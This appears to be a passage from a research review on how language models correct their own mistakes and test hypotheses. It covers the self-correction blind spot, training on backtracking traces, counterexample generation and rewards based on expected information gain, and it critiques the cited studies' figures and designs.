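Mercier and Sperber argue that people look harder for faults in other people's claims than in their own. If so, models trained on human text might do the same. Tsui tested this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the printed example, the model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply already began with "The answer is 3", it ended the reply there.

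Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and argues that it arises because training data rarely show anyone fixing a mistake. If so, training on traces that contain mistakes and recoveries should narrow the gap and might also teach models to test their hypotheses.

### Measuring the blind spot

To plant a mistake in a model's reply, Tsui wrote the beginning of the reply and had the model continue it. The measure compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

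blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On grade-school mathematics problems with a planted error, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 97%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without long reasoning and three sets of problems was 64.5%.

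A model that fixes the user's error evidently knows enough to fix it. But the two conditions also differ in where the model starts: a model that continues its own reply is partway through an answer and may just finish it, whereas a model that replies to a user starts a new answer and may solve the problem without examining the user's attempt. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these explanations. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models often needed only a prompt to start checking.

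The blind spot also explains fewer of the mistakes that models make on their own. Tsui showed three models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, and the models fixed only 4.3 to 10.8%. The rest may have been too hard for the models to fix in either case.

### Fine-tuning on a reasoning model's traces

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from a public dataset written by a reasoning model. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer after a planted error.

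| Problems | Own error, before | Own error, after | User's error, before | User's error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because on two of the three sets the model also got worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrows the gap. But the model did correct far more of the errors in its own replies. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit rather than new mathematical knowledge.

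As a control, Tsui fine-tuned the model on the same data with the correction content removed, and concluded that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction. The control is imperfect because the remaining solutions still ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which resembles correction.

This is good evidence that training data can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused it, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for the cause in how generating a token might suppress a model's ability to detect an error in it.

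Tsui's results for Qwen3 also complicate the explanation. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 89.4% of the errors planted in its own text. With reasoning off, the same weights reached it after 4.5%. Training had taught the model to correct itself, but only in the mode where it writes long traces.

Tsui calls the 5,306 examples error-correction traces, but selected them at random from those under a length limit rather than for containing corrections. The evidence that such data contain corrections is a count of words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which models also use when confirming a right answer. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections in mathematics confirm the first answer. If the same is true of Tsui's traces, a model learned to correct planted errors from traces whose reflections mostly confirmed first answers.

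Results from DeepSeek's distilled models support the same conclusion. On the grade-school problems, Llama-3.3-70B overcame 27.5% of the errors planted in its own reply, while the version fine-tuned on R1's filtered traces overcame 91.6%.

A trace may teach useful habits even if its answer is wrong. Gandhi and others (2025), as cited in *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), found that traces with habits such as verification and backtracking helped despite wrong answers. Guha and colleagues later found that no answer filter clearly beat keeping every trace, which is consistent with that result.

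### Three ways to write a recovery

*Project Aletheia* (Dixit, Liang and Telang, 2026) used traces in which the model explicitly abandons a step. The traces solve logic puzzles in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every constraint holds. The researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose values, check them, write a conflict marker when a constraint failed, and then undo the choice. A program confirmed the final solution in 496 of 500 traces. For the control, the researchers deleted the conflicts and abandoned steps from the same traces, leaving only the steps that led to the solution.

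Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested both on 40 new puzzles. The model trained on full traces backtracked in 2 of 40 outputs, and the control in none. If the training made no difference, two backtracking outputs would both come from the full-trace model about a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence of an effect. Also, an output counted as backtracking only if it contained the conflict marker, which was absent from the control model's training data. They do not report how many puzzles either model solved.

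In the output the paper presents as representative, the model sets a variable to false because of the first constraint, finds that this violates the second, and switches it to true. It doesn't recheck the first constraint, which the switch may violate. The model seems to have learned to imitate corrections without necessarily learning how to fix a mistake.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to identify which steps to abandon. One model reasons a step at a time, another translates each step into formal logic, and the solver checks whether the conclusion follows. When a step scores too low, the first model tries again. A training trace with a mistake contains the previously accepted steps, the rejected step, a backtracking marker and the accepted continuation. The researchers fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 traces, some of which had no mistakes.

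In one output, a fine-tuned model had to decide whether Sally, a "yumpus", is not bitter. It first concluded that she is not opaque, wrote the marker, and then followed the right chain of premises. The conclusion it abandoned was true, since the premises state that no yumpus is opaque, but it did not help answer the question.

As a control, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on data without backtracking. On all eight benchmarks, the version trained with backtracking had a larger share of steps that passed the solver. It also scored higher when each right answer was weighted by that share. This suggests that the recoveries had a benefit beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning on correct reasoning.

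Compared with the models before fine-tuning, though, the fine-tuned models improved mostly in their answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1%, but the share of its steps that failed the check also rose slightly, from 41.7% to 43.2%. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.1%, and its share of failed steps rose from 37.9% to 46.3%. The models may have later abandoned some of the failed steps, but there is no sign in these figures that their reasoning became sounder overall.

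Beresnev and colleagues had models explore partial solutions while an exact checker labelled the failures. Each training example shows a partial solution and whether to continue, finish or return to a particular earlier step. They trained the control model only on correct solutions.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With failures and recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
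| Small Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden network, the model moves from node to node towards a goal and sees only the exits from its current node. It can't know in advance which exits lead to a dead end, so a model that never backtracks succeeds only by luck. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn to backtrack after a failure and that training on correct solutions alone may not teach it to.

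The gains on the other tasks are harder to attribute to recovery, because exploration also gave the model extra examples of successful steps. In Blocksworld, the model solved nearly 700 problems that the control did not, though backtracking helped with only about 11% of them. In Sudoku, more training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return to, but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

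### Backtracking in quantum field theory

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The model already backtracked often. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's traces that reached the right answer, and trained another by reinforcement learning on the same problems. They counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate" in 8,000 traces from each model.

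| Backtracks per trace | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 24.2 | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Right answers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Wrong answers | 31.4 | 19.9 | 27.7 |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations cut backtracking by 40%. Keeping only traces with correct answers may have contributed. In the original model, correct attempts contained less than half as much backtracking as incorrect ones, probably because the problems were easier. If the teacher's traces followed the same pattern, the filter would have removed many of those with the most backtracking. The student may also have adopted the teacher's wording for corrections, which the phrase count could miss.

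Although the fine-tuned model backtracked less, its accuracy on new problems like those in training rose from 39.4% to 58.4%, compared with 54.1% after reinforcement learning. But the model trained by reinforcement learning did better on problems from textbooks and lecture notes (14.4% against 10.1%) and on problems from research papers (25.0% against 19.5%). Backtracking may help more when a problem is unfamiliar, although the two training methods differ in many other ways.

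Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. A simpler explanation is that the model now solved problems on which it had always backtracked a lot. Suppose the only change was that right answers rose from 39% to 54% of attempts, and that the newly right attempts contained as much backtracking as the average wrong attempt did before. The average for right answers would then be

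(0.39 × 12.9 + 0.15 × 31.4) / 0.54 ≈ 18,

which is most of the way to 20.6. Comparing the amount of backtracking on each problem before and after training would show how much the model's behaviour really changed.

### Making mistakes on cue

In both *Project Aletheia* and *LogicTrack*, fine-tuning makes the mistake more probable as well as the recovery. A student could therefore learn to write a mistake it would not otherwise have made, followed by a marker and a correction. The risk seems greater in *Project Aletheia* because the teacher was instructed to produce backtracking, whereas the rejected steps in *LogicTrack* are errors that models actually made.

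One remedy is to keep the mistake in the text but leave it out of the sum that training lowers:

−Σ mᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where mᵢ is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all others. The student then learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make one. Beresnev and colleagues' examples work in much the same way, since the failed branch is part of the input and the model learns only the next action.

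The training method in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* also keeps the mistake out of the text the student learns to write. The teacher is a copy of the model that is shown an earlier attempt and told whether it was right. The student answers without that information, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. With this method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.1% to 91.9%. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on clean rewrites of successful attempts, accuracy fell to 76.9%. The paper suggests that imitating the rewrites pulled the student away from its own way of writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing mistakes.

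These studies do not directly test whether student models learn to make mistakes and then correct them as a routine. Researchers could test this by training one student on traces with mistakes and another on traces without them, then comparing how often each student's first attempt at a step is wrong on problems both can solve. If the student trained on mistakes makes more errors and promptly fixes them, its higher correction rate is not an improvement.

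### Why the mathematics result was different

Kang and colleagues found no effect when they varied the share of corrective traces in mathematics, which seems to conflict with Tsui's 76% reduction. However, Kang's training set with no corrections still consisted of long traces full of re-checking, whereas Tsui started with a model that rarely re-checked anything. The two results are compatible if a student model can learn to re-check from either corrective traces or long traces without corrections, and extra examples of successful repairs add little after that.

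The errors also differed. Tsui planted mistakes in problems that the models could often solve, while Kang and colleagues' student models had to repair their own mistakes, many of them on problems that were probably too hard. When Tsui tested natural errors, the models fixed at most about a tenth of them, even when the errors were presented as a user's, which suggests that this difference matters a lot.

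In the hidden network, the environment also signals when the model has reached a dead end, but a student re-checking a mathematics problem gets no such signal. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of earlier work, found that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available. Training on recoveries may therefore help most when a model can detect that it has failed and only has to learn what to do next.

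### Repairing an error and looking for one

Testing a hypothesis takes more than recovering from failures and rereading earlier work. Wason's first-year student got a "yes" for each of her first four triples, so she had no failure to recover from, and rereading her work would not have exposed her mistake. She needed to try a new triple that could get a different answer under Wason's rule than under hers.

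A planted arithmetic error is different because the question contains everything needed to find it, so a model can discover the error by solving the problem again. A dead end in the hidden network is even easier to handle, since the model only has to respond to it. Recovery traces can teach a model to do both, but they give it little practice in choosing what new evidence to gather. Jhaveri and colleagues addressed that choice directly with the think-in-opposites traces they used for distillation.

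Recovery traces could still reduce one kind of confirmation bias, which is keeping a hypothesis after the evidence has contradicted it. The chemistry agent that submitted isopropyl ester after rejecting it had already found the evidence it needed. Training on recoveries might have taught it to return to its list of candidates.

Researchers could distinguish repairing a guess from testing it by giving the 2-4-6 game to models trained with and without recoveries. If the training teaches only repair, the models trained on recoveries should abandon a guess more often after a result contradicts it, but should be no better at choosing triples that could contradict it. To measure repair alone, the researchers could give both groups the same contradictory results, so that neither benefits from choosing better tests.

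## Training models to find counterexamples

Besides training models to recover from mistakes, researchers have trained them to look for evidence against a claim by finding counterexamples. If a claim says that a conclusion follows from certain conditions, a counterexample is a case where all the conditions hold but the conclusion is false. It refutes the claim just as a negative test that gets a "yes" refutes a guess in the rule games.

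### Breaking incorrect programs

The 2025 benchmark REFUTE tests whether models can find an input on which an incorrect solution to a programming problem fails. The best models found one for fewer than 9% of the incorrect solutions, although their official ratings implied that they could solve up to 48% of the problems themselves. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason to train models on counterexamples.

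Newer models do far better on a similar test. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected incorrect programs that had passed an incomplete set of tests. They gave each model tools for running code and up to five rounds of feedback. DeepSeek V3.2 found counterexamples for 65% of the programs with reasoning on and 24% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 24% with reasoning on and 10% with it off. The programs and tools differ from REFUTE's, so the rise from 9% to 65% doesn't measure progress. But each on-off comparison compares a model with itself, so writing out reasoning does help models refute someone else's work.

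Every target program in these tests is wrong, so a model isn't penalized for assuming that there is always a fault to find. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) acknowledges that the 1,525 faulty programs it takes from another benchmark have the same limit, because they can't show whether a judge accepts correct programs.

### A false conjecture and its checker

Zouak and colleagues took 6,748 undergraduate theorems in algebra, number theory and real analysis and removed one hypothesis at a time, which often makes a theorem false. Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered the results and wrote a short checking program for each. The final dataset, SymCE, has 4,707 conjectures.

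One of them concerns √a + √b, where a and b belong to a field F, such as the rational numbers Q. In the original theorem, if none of a, b and ab is a square in F, then x⁴ − 2(a + b)x² + (a − b)² is the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, so no nonzero polynomial of lower degree over F has √a + √b as a root. The false version omits the assumption that a is not a square.

The model answers with one line of Python that specifies F, a and b, or with NONE if it finds no counterexample. The checker runs the line and returns "true" or "false" for each remaining hypothesis and for whether the conclusion fails. The examples below show the results for five possible answers, with the two rewards that Zouak and colleagues used in reinforcement learning.

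| Answer | b not a square | ab not a square | Conclusion fails | Outcome reward | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, a = 1, b = 2 | True | True | True | 1 | 1.00 |
| Q, a = 2, b = 3 | True | True | False | 0 | 0.35 |
| Q, a = 1, b = 4 | False | False | True | 1 | 0.75 |
| NONE | | | | 0 | −0.20 |
| A line that does not run | | | | −1 | −0.90 |

Only the first answer is a counterexample. It gives 1 + √2, which is already a zero of x² − 2x − 1. The partial-credit reward adds 0.65 if the conclusion fails, 0.10 for the right format and up to 0.25 for satisfying the remaining hypotheses. It subtracts 0.30 for answering NONE and 1 for a line that doesn't run. The outcome reward depends only on whether the line runs and the conclusion fails, so by the published formula the third answer also gets the full reward, even though it breaks both hypotheses.

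The checkers themselves seem reliable. One of the researchers judged 177 of their decisions independently and agreed with 173.

### Learning to refute everything

Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on counterexamples to 1,000 of the conjectures. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 others, using one of the two rewards. They tested each version on 201 new false conjectures and 347 true theorems. The table shows averages over four training runs.

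| Model | Finds a counterexample to a false conjecture | Recognises a true theorem (prompt as in training) | Recognises a true theorem (asked "true or false?") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned on counterexamples | 34% | 0% | 16% |
| Then outcome reward | 46% | 66% | 75% |
| Then partial-credit reward | 49% | 33% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on counterexamples alone hardly improved the model's ability to find them, and when given the training prompt, the model no longer recognised any true theorems. For example, one theorem says that if a sequence of continuous functions converges in a certain way, its limit is continuous. The fine-tuned model offered fₙ(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 as a counterexample. This is a textbook example of a sequence with a discontinuous limit, but it does not converge in the way the theorem requires. The model had learned what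 a counterexample looks like, but not to check that it had one. Its score on grade-school mathematics barely changed, so it had not lost skill in general.

The starting figures of 27% and 36% are misleadingly low. When asked directly, the untrained model ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 62% of the theorems. It called 36% true and 2.6% false, so it was right on 93% of those it judged. A looser scoring rule accepted the last "true" or "false" in an unfinished answer. Under that rule, with the training prompt, the untrained model recognised 86% of the theorems, compared with 69% for the model trained on the outcome reward. The fine-tuned model scored zero under both rules, so its collapse is well established. But it is doubtful that reinforcement learning made the model better than the untrained one at recognising true theorems.

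### What the rewards taught

With the training prompt, the model trained on partial credit recognised true theorems 33 percentage points less often than the one trained on outcomes. Zouak and colleagues attribute this to how each reward scores the answer NONE. Under partial credit, an object that satisfies the hypotheses but isn't a counterexample earns 0.35, while NONE is penalised by 0.20, so the model learns to always propose an object. Under the outcome reward, both score 0, so the model still answers NONE when given a true theorem.

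This is plausible, but the partial-credit formula also adds an explicit penalty for NONE, which would otherwise earn 0.10. A third run with partial credit but no penalty would show how much each contributed.

It is also odd that the outcome reward helped at all, because SymCE was built to contain only false conjectures, and NONE always earns zero. If an attempt has a chance s of making the conclusion fail and a chance e of not running, its expected reward is s − e, so NONE is better only when e is larger than s. On the test conjectures, about 18% of the fine-tuned model's answers did not run, so NONE would have been the safer answer on the hardest ones. The model may have learned to answer NONE when it found no promising counterexample, which is also its situation when the theorem is true.

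The false conjectures help to show what the rewards changed. In the first training run, the outcome model recognised 65% of true theorems and wrongly answered NONE to 10% of false conjectures. The partial-credit model's figures were 34% and 2%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer, combines such rates into

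d′ = z(share of true theorems recognised) − z(share of false conjectures given NONE),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. This gives 0.40 + 1.28 = 1.68 for the outcome model and −0.40 + 2.05 = 1.65 for the partial-credit model. The estimate is rough, since 2% is only about four conjectures. But it suggests that the two models could tell true from false about equally well, and that partial credit mainly made the model more reluctant to answer NONE.

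The collapse replicated in all six fine-tuning runs, four with Qwen3-4B and two with Google's Gemma-3-4B. With the training prompt, recognition fell to zero in every run. The outcome reward's advantage over partial credit was 22 to 42 points in the four Qwen runs. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a theorem was true, that advantage averaged only 4 points and reversed in one run. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so nobody knows whether a larger model would collapse too.

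### When almost every attempt fails

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, also made training problems by removing hypotheses, but in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. From about 322,000 theorems they made 575,000 candidate problems, some of which may have no counterexample because the removed hypothesis was unnecessary. One model proposed a counterexample and a second wrote a Lean proof that it worked. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the successful attempts and repeated the process, much as in *STaR*.

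On hard problems this loop stalls because every attempt fails, leaving nothing to train on. Li and colleagues therefore also rewarded the system for an easier step, proving that the candidate violates the hypothesis they removed from the theorem. Any counterexample to the weakened theorem must violate that hypothesis, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In the √a + √b example, a has to be a square. The reward for this proof has a weight of 0.2, and the main reward, for proving that the candidate is a counterexample, has a weight of 0.8. With both rewards, the system solved about 49% of held-out problems on the first try, compared with 43% for the main reward alone.

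This partial credit is better targeted than SymCE's. SymCE gives 0.35 to the pair a = 2, b = 3, which can't be a counterexample. Li and colleagues' scheme would give it nothing, because 2 is not a square in Q. But their scheme can still give credit to a bad proposal, because Lean confirms that the proof is valid without checking that it uses the proposed example.

Most of the improvement came from writing proofs. Li and colleagues tested each trained model with the untrained version of the other.

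| Proposes the counterexample | Writes the proof | Solved at first try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 26.2% |
| Trained | Untrained | 30.9% |
| Untrained | Trained | 47.2% |
| Trained | Trained | 49.8% |

Li and colleagues did not report whether their models still recognise true theorems. Their training examples are all successful refutations, so they include no case where the right response is to keep the claim. In Lean, a model that tries to refute everything wastes computing time but does little other harm, because the checker rejects false refutations. A scientific agent usually has no such checker, so the same habit could lead it to reject a correct hypothesis.

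### Keeping true hypotheses

For anyone designing traces to counter confirmation bias, SymCE is a warning that a model shown only refutations may learn to refute everything. The training data should include true hypotheses, and the model should earn something for keeping them. Suppose a valid counterexample earns 1, NONE earns 1 when the claim is true, and every other answer earns 0. If the model gives the claim a probability q of being true, and would find a counterexample with probability s if it were false, then NONE earns q on average and an attempt earns (1 − q)s. Keeping the claim is better when

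q > s / (1 + s).

To earn the most reward, a model that finds half of all counterexamples should keep any claim it considers more than one-third likely to be true. It therefore has to judge how likely each claim is to be true. If the training data contains no true claims, that probability is always 0, so the model has nothing to judge.

SymCE doesn't test this remedy. Zouak and colleagues deliberately left out true theorems, arguing that adding them would remove the effect they wanted to study. Mixing the examples may also not be enough without the reward. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of corrected and confirmed answers, and it learned to leave its answers alone whether they were right or wrong. The lesson from SymCE applies to reasoning traces only by analogy, since SymCE scores only a one-line counterexample and not the reasoning before it.

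### Ability and habit

A model may be able to refute a claim but seldom try to. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring that ability separately from the tendency to use it. They gave 12 models 173 programs that language models had written and that contained subtle bugs. When told that a program had a bug, the models wrote a test that exposed it 61% of the time. When they first had to decide whether there was a bug, they did so 50% of the time. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 69% to 48%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 80% to 75%.

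The models wrongly judged 29% of the programs correct. When told about the bug, they could expose it in about a third of those programs, so they had the ability but had not used it. In the rest, they probably could not find the bug at all. Because all 173 programs were faulty, the test does not show how often the models would reject a correct one.

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 tasks about whether a C program has a given property, such as always terminating. Most reliably confirmed properties that held, but the models varied widely in detecting violations and did much worse on longer programs. A tendency to approve would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of finding a violation in a long program.

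The strongest evidence of ability comes from October 2026, when AI systems refuted several long-held assumptions in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Each assumption was that no algorithm could solve a certain problem faster than some limit, so a single faster algorithm is a counterexample. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the assumptions that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.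 An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

So models can overturn claims that experts had relied on for years. But these were other people's claims, already famous as open questions, and a published refutation doesn't show how often a model accepted its own false ideas without testing them. To measure this, researchers would have to record how often a model looks for a counterexample to something it has just proposed without being told to.

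## Rewarding tests for the information they yield

The SymCE experiments showed that a model trained only on refutations may learn to refute true claims too. Developers could instead reward a model for choosing tests that distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, regardless of which one is right. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the uncertainty over the hypotheses before a test minus the uncertainty expected to remain after it.

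Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a test x is

EIG(x) = H(before the test) − Σ p(y) × H(after answer y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If every hypothesis predicts "yes" or "no" without error, this equals the entropy of the predicted answer. Such a test yields at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely, and nothing when the answer is already certain.

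### Four rules for 2-4-6

Suppose a player has seen that 2-4-6 fits and considers four rules equally likely. The table shows what each rule predicts for four possible tests.

| Triple | Even numbers rising by two | Any numbers rising by two | Any increasing numbers | Any three even numbers | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| 3-5-7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 bit |
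| 1-2-9 | No | No | Yes | No | 0.81 bits |
| 9-5-1 | No | No | No | No | 0 bits |

For 1-2-9, a "yes" leaves one rule and no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves three rules and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The probability of a "no" is 0.75, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

The triple 3-5-7 is a negative test for someone whose current guess is "even numbers rising by two" and a positive test for someone whose guess is "any increasing numbers". It yields 1 bit of information for both, provided they give the four rules the same probabilities. A researcher has to know the player's current guess to label a test as positive or negative, which is why Jhaveri and colleagues made their models alternate between guessing and testing. Calculating the information requires a list of hypotheses and their probabilities rather than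 the current guess.

A model rewarded for negative tests could play 9-5-1, then 11-7-3 and similar sequences. These are negative tests of all four rules, so they would earn the full reward, but the model would learn nothing from them. A reward for information would give them 0. Such uninformative tests may help explain why the opposites prompt doubled two models' ratio of negative to positive tests in the game with 12 listed rules but hardly changed their success. Researchers could check this explanation in that game because its rules are known and equally likely.

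Rewarding the chance of a falsifying result, which Klayman and Ha analysed, would also favour different tests. If the player's guess is "any increasing numbers", 1-2-9 has a 75% chance of refuting it, compared with 50% for 3-5-7. But if 1-2-9 refutes the guess, three possible rules remain. Whatever the result of 3-5-7, testing 4-8-20 next identifies the rule, so the player needs two tests in total. Starting with 1-2-9 takes 2.25 tests on average.

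Real answers are often uncertain even when the hypothesis is known. The general formula therefore subtracts that uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(answer) − average of H(answer if the hypothesis is true).

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous man. Asking whether he is European is worth 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is worth only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because someone who knew his identity would still be unsure of the answer. A model therefore cannot earn this reward merely by asking questions with unpredictable answers.

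### Training on the reward

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, with expected information gain as the reward. The model played Twenty Questions, where it had to identify a hidden animal by asking questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". On each turn it wrote a reasoning trace and then a question.

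The researchers fixed a list of 200 animals and treated them as equally likely at the start of a game. For each animal and question, GPT-5 estimated the probability of each answer. Multiplying these estimates over the earlier turns, and rescaling them to sum to 1, gives every animal's current probability. The reward for the next question is

r = Σ p(θ | h) Σ p(y | θ, x) × log [p(y | θ, x) / p(y | h, x)],

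where θ is an animal, h the game so far, x the question and y an answer. The first sum runs over animals and the second over answers. Training compared eight attempts from the same point in a game, as in DeepSeek's method. The score applied to the trace as well as the question, so the model could learn whatever reasoning led to informative questions.

This reward averages over all the animals that are still possible instead of using only the one hidden in that game, partly to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. At the start of a game, "Is it a zebra?" yields 7.6 bits if the animal is a zebra and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of only 0.05 bits. If the reward used only the hidden animal, this question would score higher in a zebra game than one that halves the list.

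The other reason is that the researchers used only 100 of the 200 animals as targets in the training games. Suppose 50 of the 200 animals lived in Africa and all 50 were targets. A first question about Africa would earn 2 bits in half of the training games and 0.42 in the other half. That averages 1.21 bits, more than a yes-or-no question can yield on average. Averaged over all 200 animals, the question earns 0.81 bits. A model trained on the average reward found 43.3% of animals, compared with 34.0% for one trained on the reward from the actual target. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%).

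The untrained model found fewer targets with reasoning on than with it off in all four categories. The version trained to reason did better than the untrained model in either setting in every category, although it had trained only on animals. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. This suggests that training the reasoning helped the skill carry over to other categories, but the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary.

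They also trained a separate copy of the model on guessing games about 150 diseases and tested it on MediQ, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations. This copy asked five questions and GPT-5 then made the diagnosis, so the comparison concerned only the questions.

| Cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 95 skin cases with diagnoses absent from training | 90.5% | 94.7% |
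| 92 cases from specialties absent from training | 84.8% | 90.2% |

These are net gains of four and five cases, so they are encouraging but uncertain.

The study is good evidence that a reward can improve how a model chooses tests. It is weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because Twenty Questions does not begin with a tempting first guess like "increasing by twos". Kriz and colleagues did not measure how often their model tested or abandoned its own guesses.

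### Tests that pay off later

A test can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the hypotheses. Calibrating an instrument, for example, makes the next measurement more informative. To reward such tests, Kriz and colleagues let the model continue for K turns and added up the gains:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for later gains.

They checked this in a small artificial task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. The tests for disease came in three blocks of eight, and only one block worked in any given case. The remaining test revealed which block worked but nothing about the disease. A model rewarded for one step learned to skip this test, while a model rewarded for two steps learned to run it first. After one test, 3.1% of diseases were identifiable with the two-step model, compared with 5.2% with the one-step model. After five tests, the figures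 were 75.0% and 30.2%.

In Twenty Questions, the benefit was small. Over three questions, the two-step model gained about 0.02 bits more per question than the one-step model, which averaged about 0.5 bits.

### Calculating the gain during use

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and calculate the gain each time it chooses a test. In BED-LLM, the model proposes hypotheses, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes questions, and the program estimates the gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target in Twenty Questions with this method and four alternatives.

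| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Have it reason first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Have it pick the most informative candidate | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Calculate the gain, without discarding hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Calculate the gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The model could propose good questions but was much worse at recognising them. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a version of the board game Battleship. The answers to 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's already followed from what the model knew, as with 8-10-12 in the example above. Choosing questions by their calculated information gain almost eliminated such redundant questions.

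However, BED-LLM took about 40 minutes per game with Gemma, 61 times as long as the model that Kriz and colleagues had trained, and improved Gemma's results only modestly. The scoring may explain part of the modest improvement, because Choudhury and colleagues counted the model's best guess after each turn, whereas in these games Gemma had to use one of its questions to name the target.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to published biology data in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A typical hypothesis was that a drug increases a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The program could choose among 16 related experiments whose results it had not yet received. The researchers trained one model, Ibis0, to estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true, and another to simulate results. For each experiment, the program simulated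 one supportive and one unsupportive result and calculated how much Ibis0's uncertainty would fall on average.

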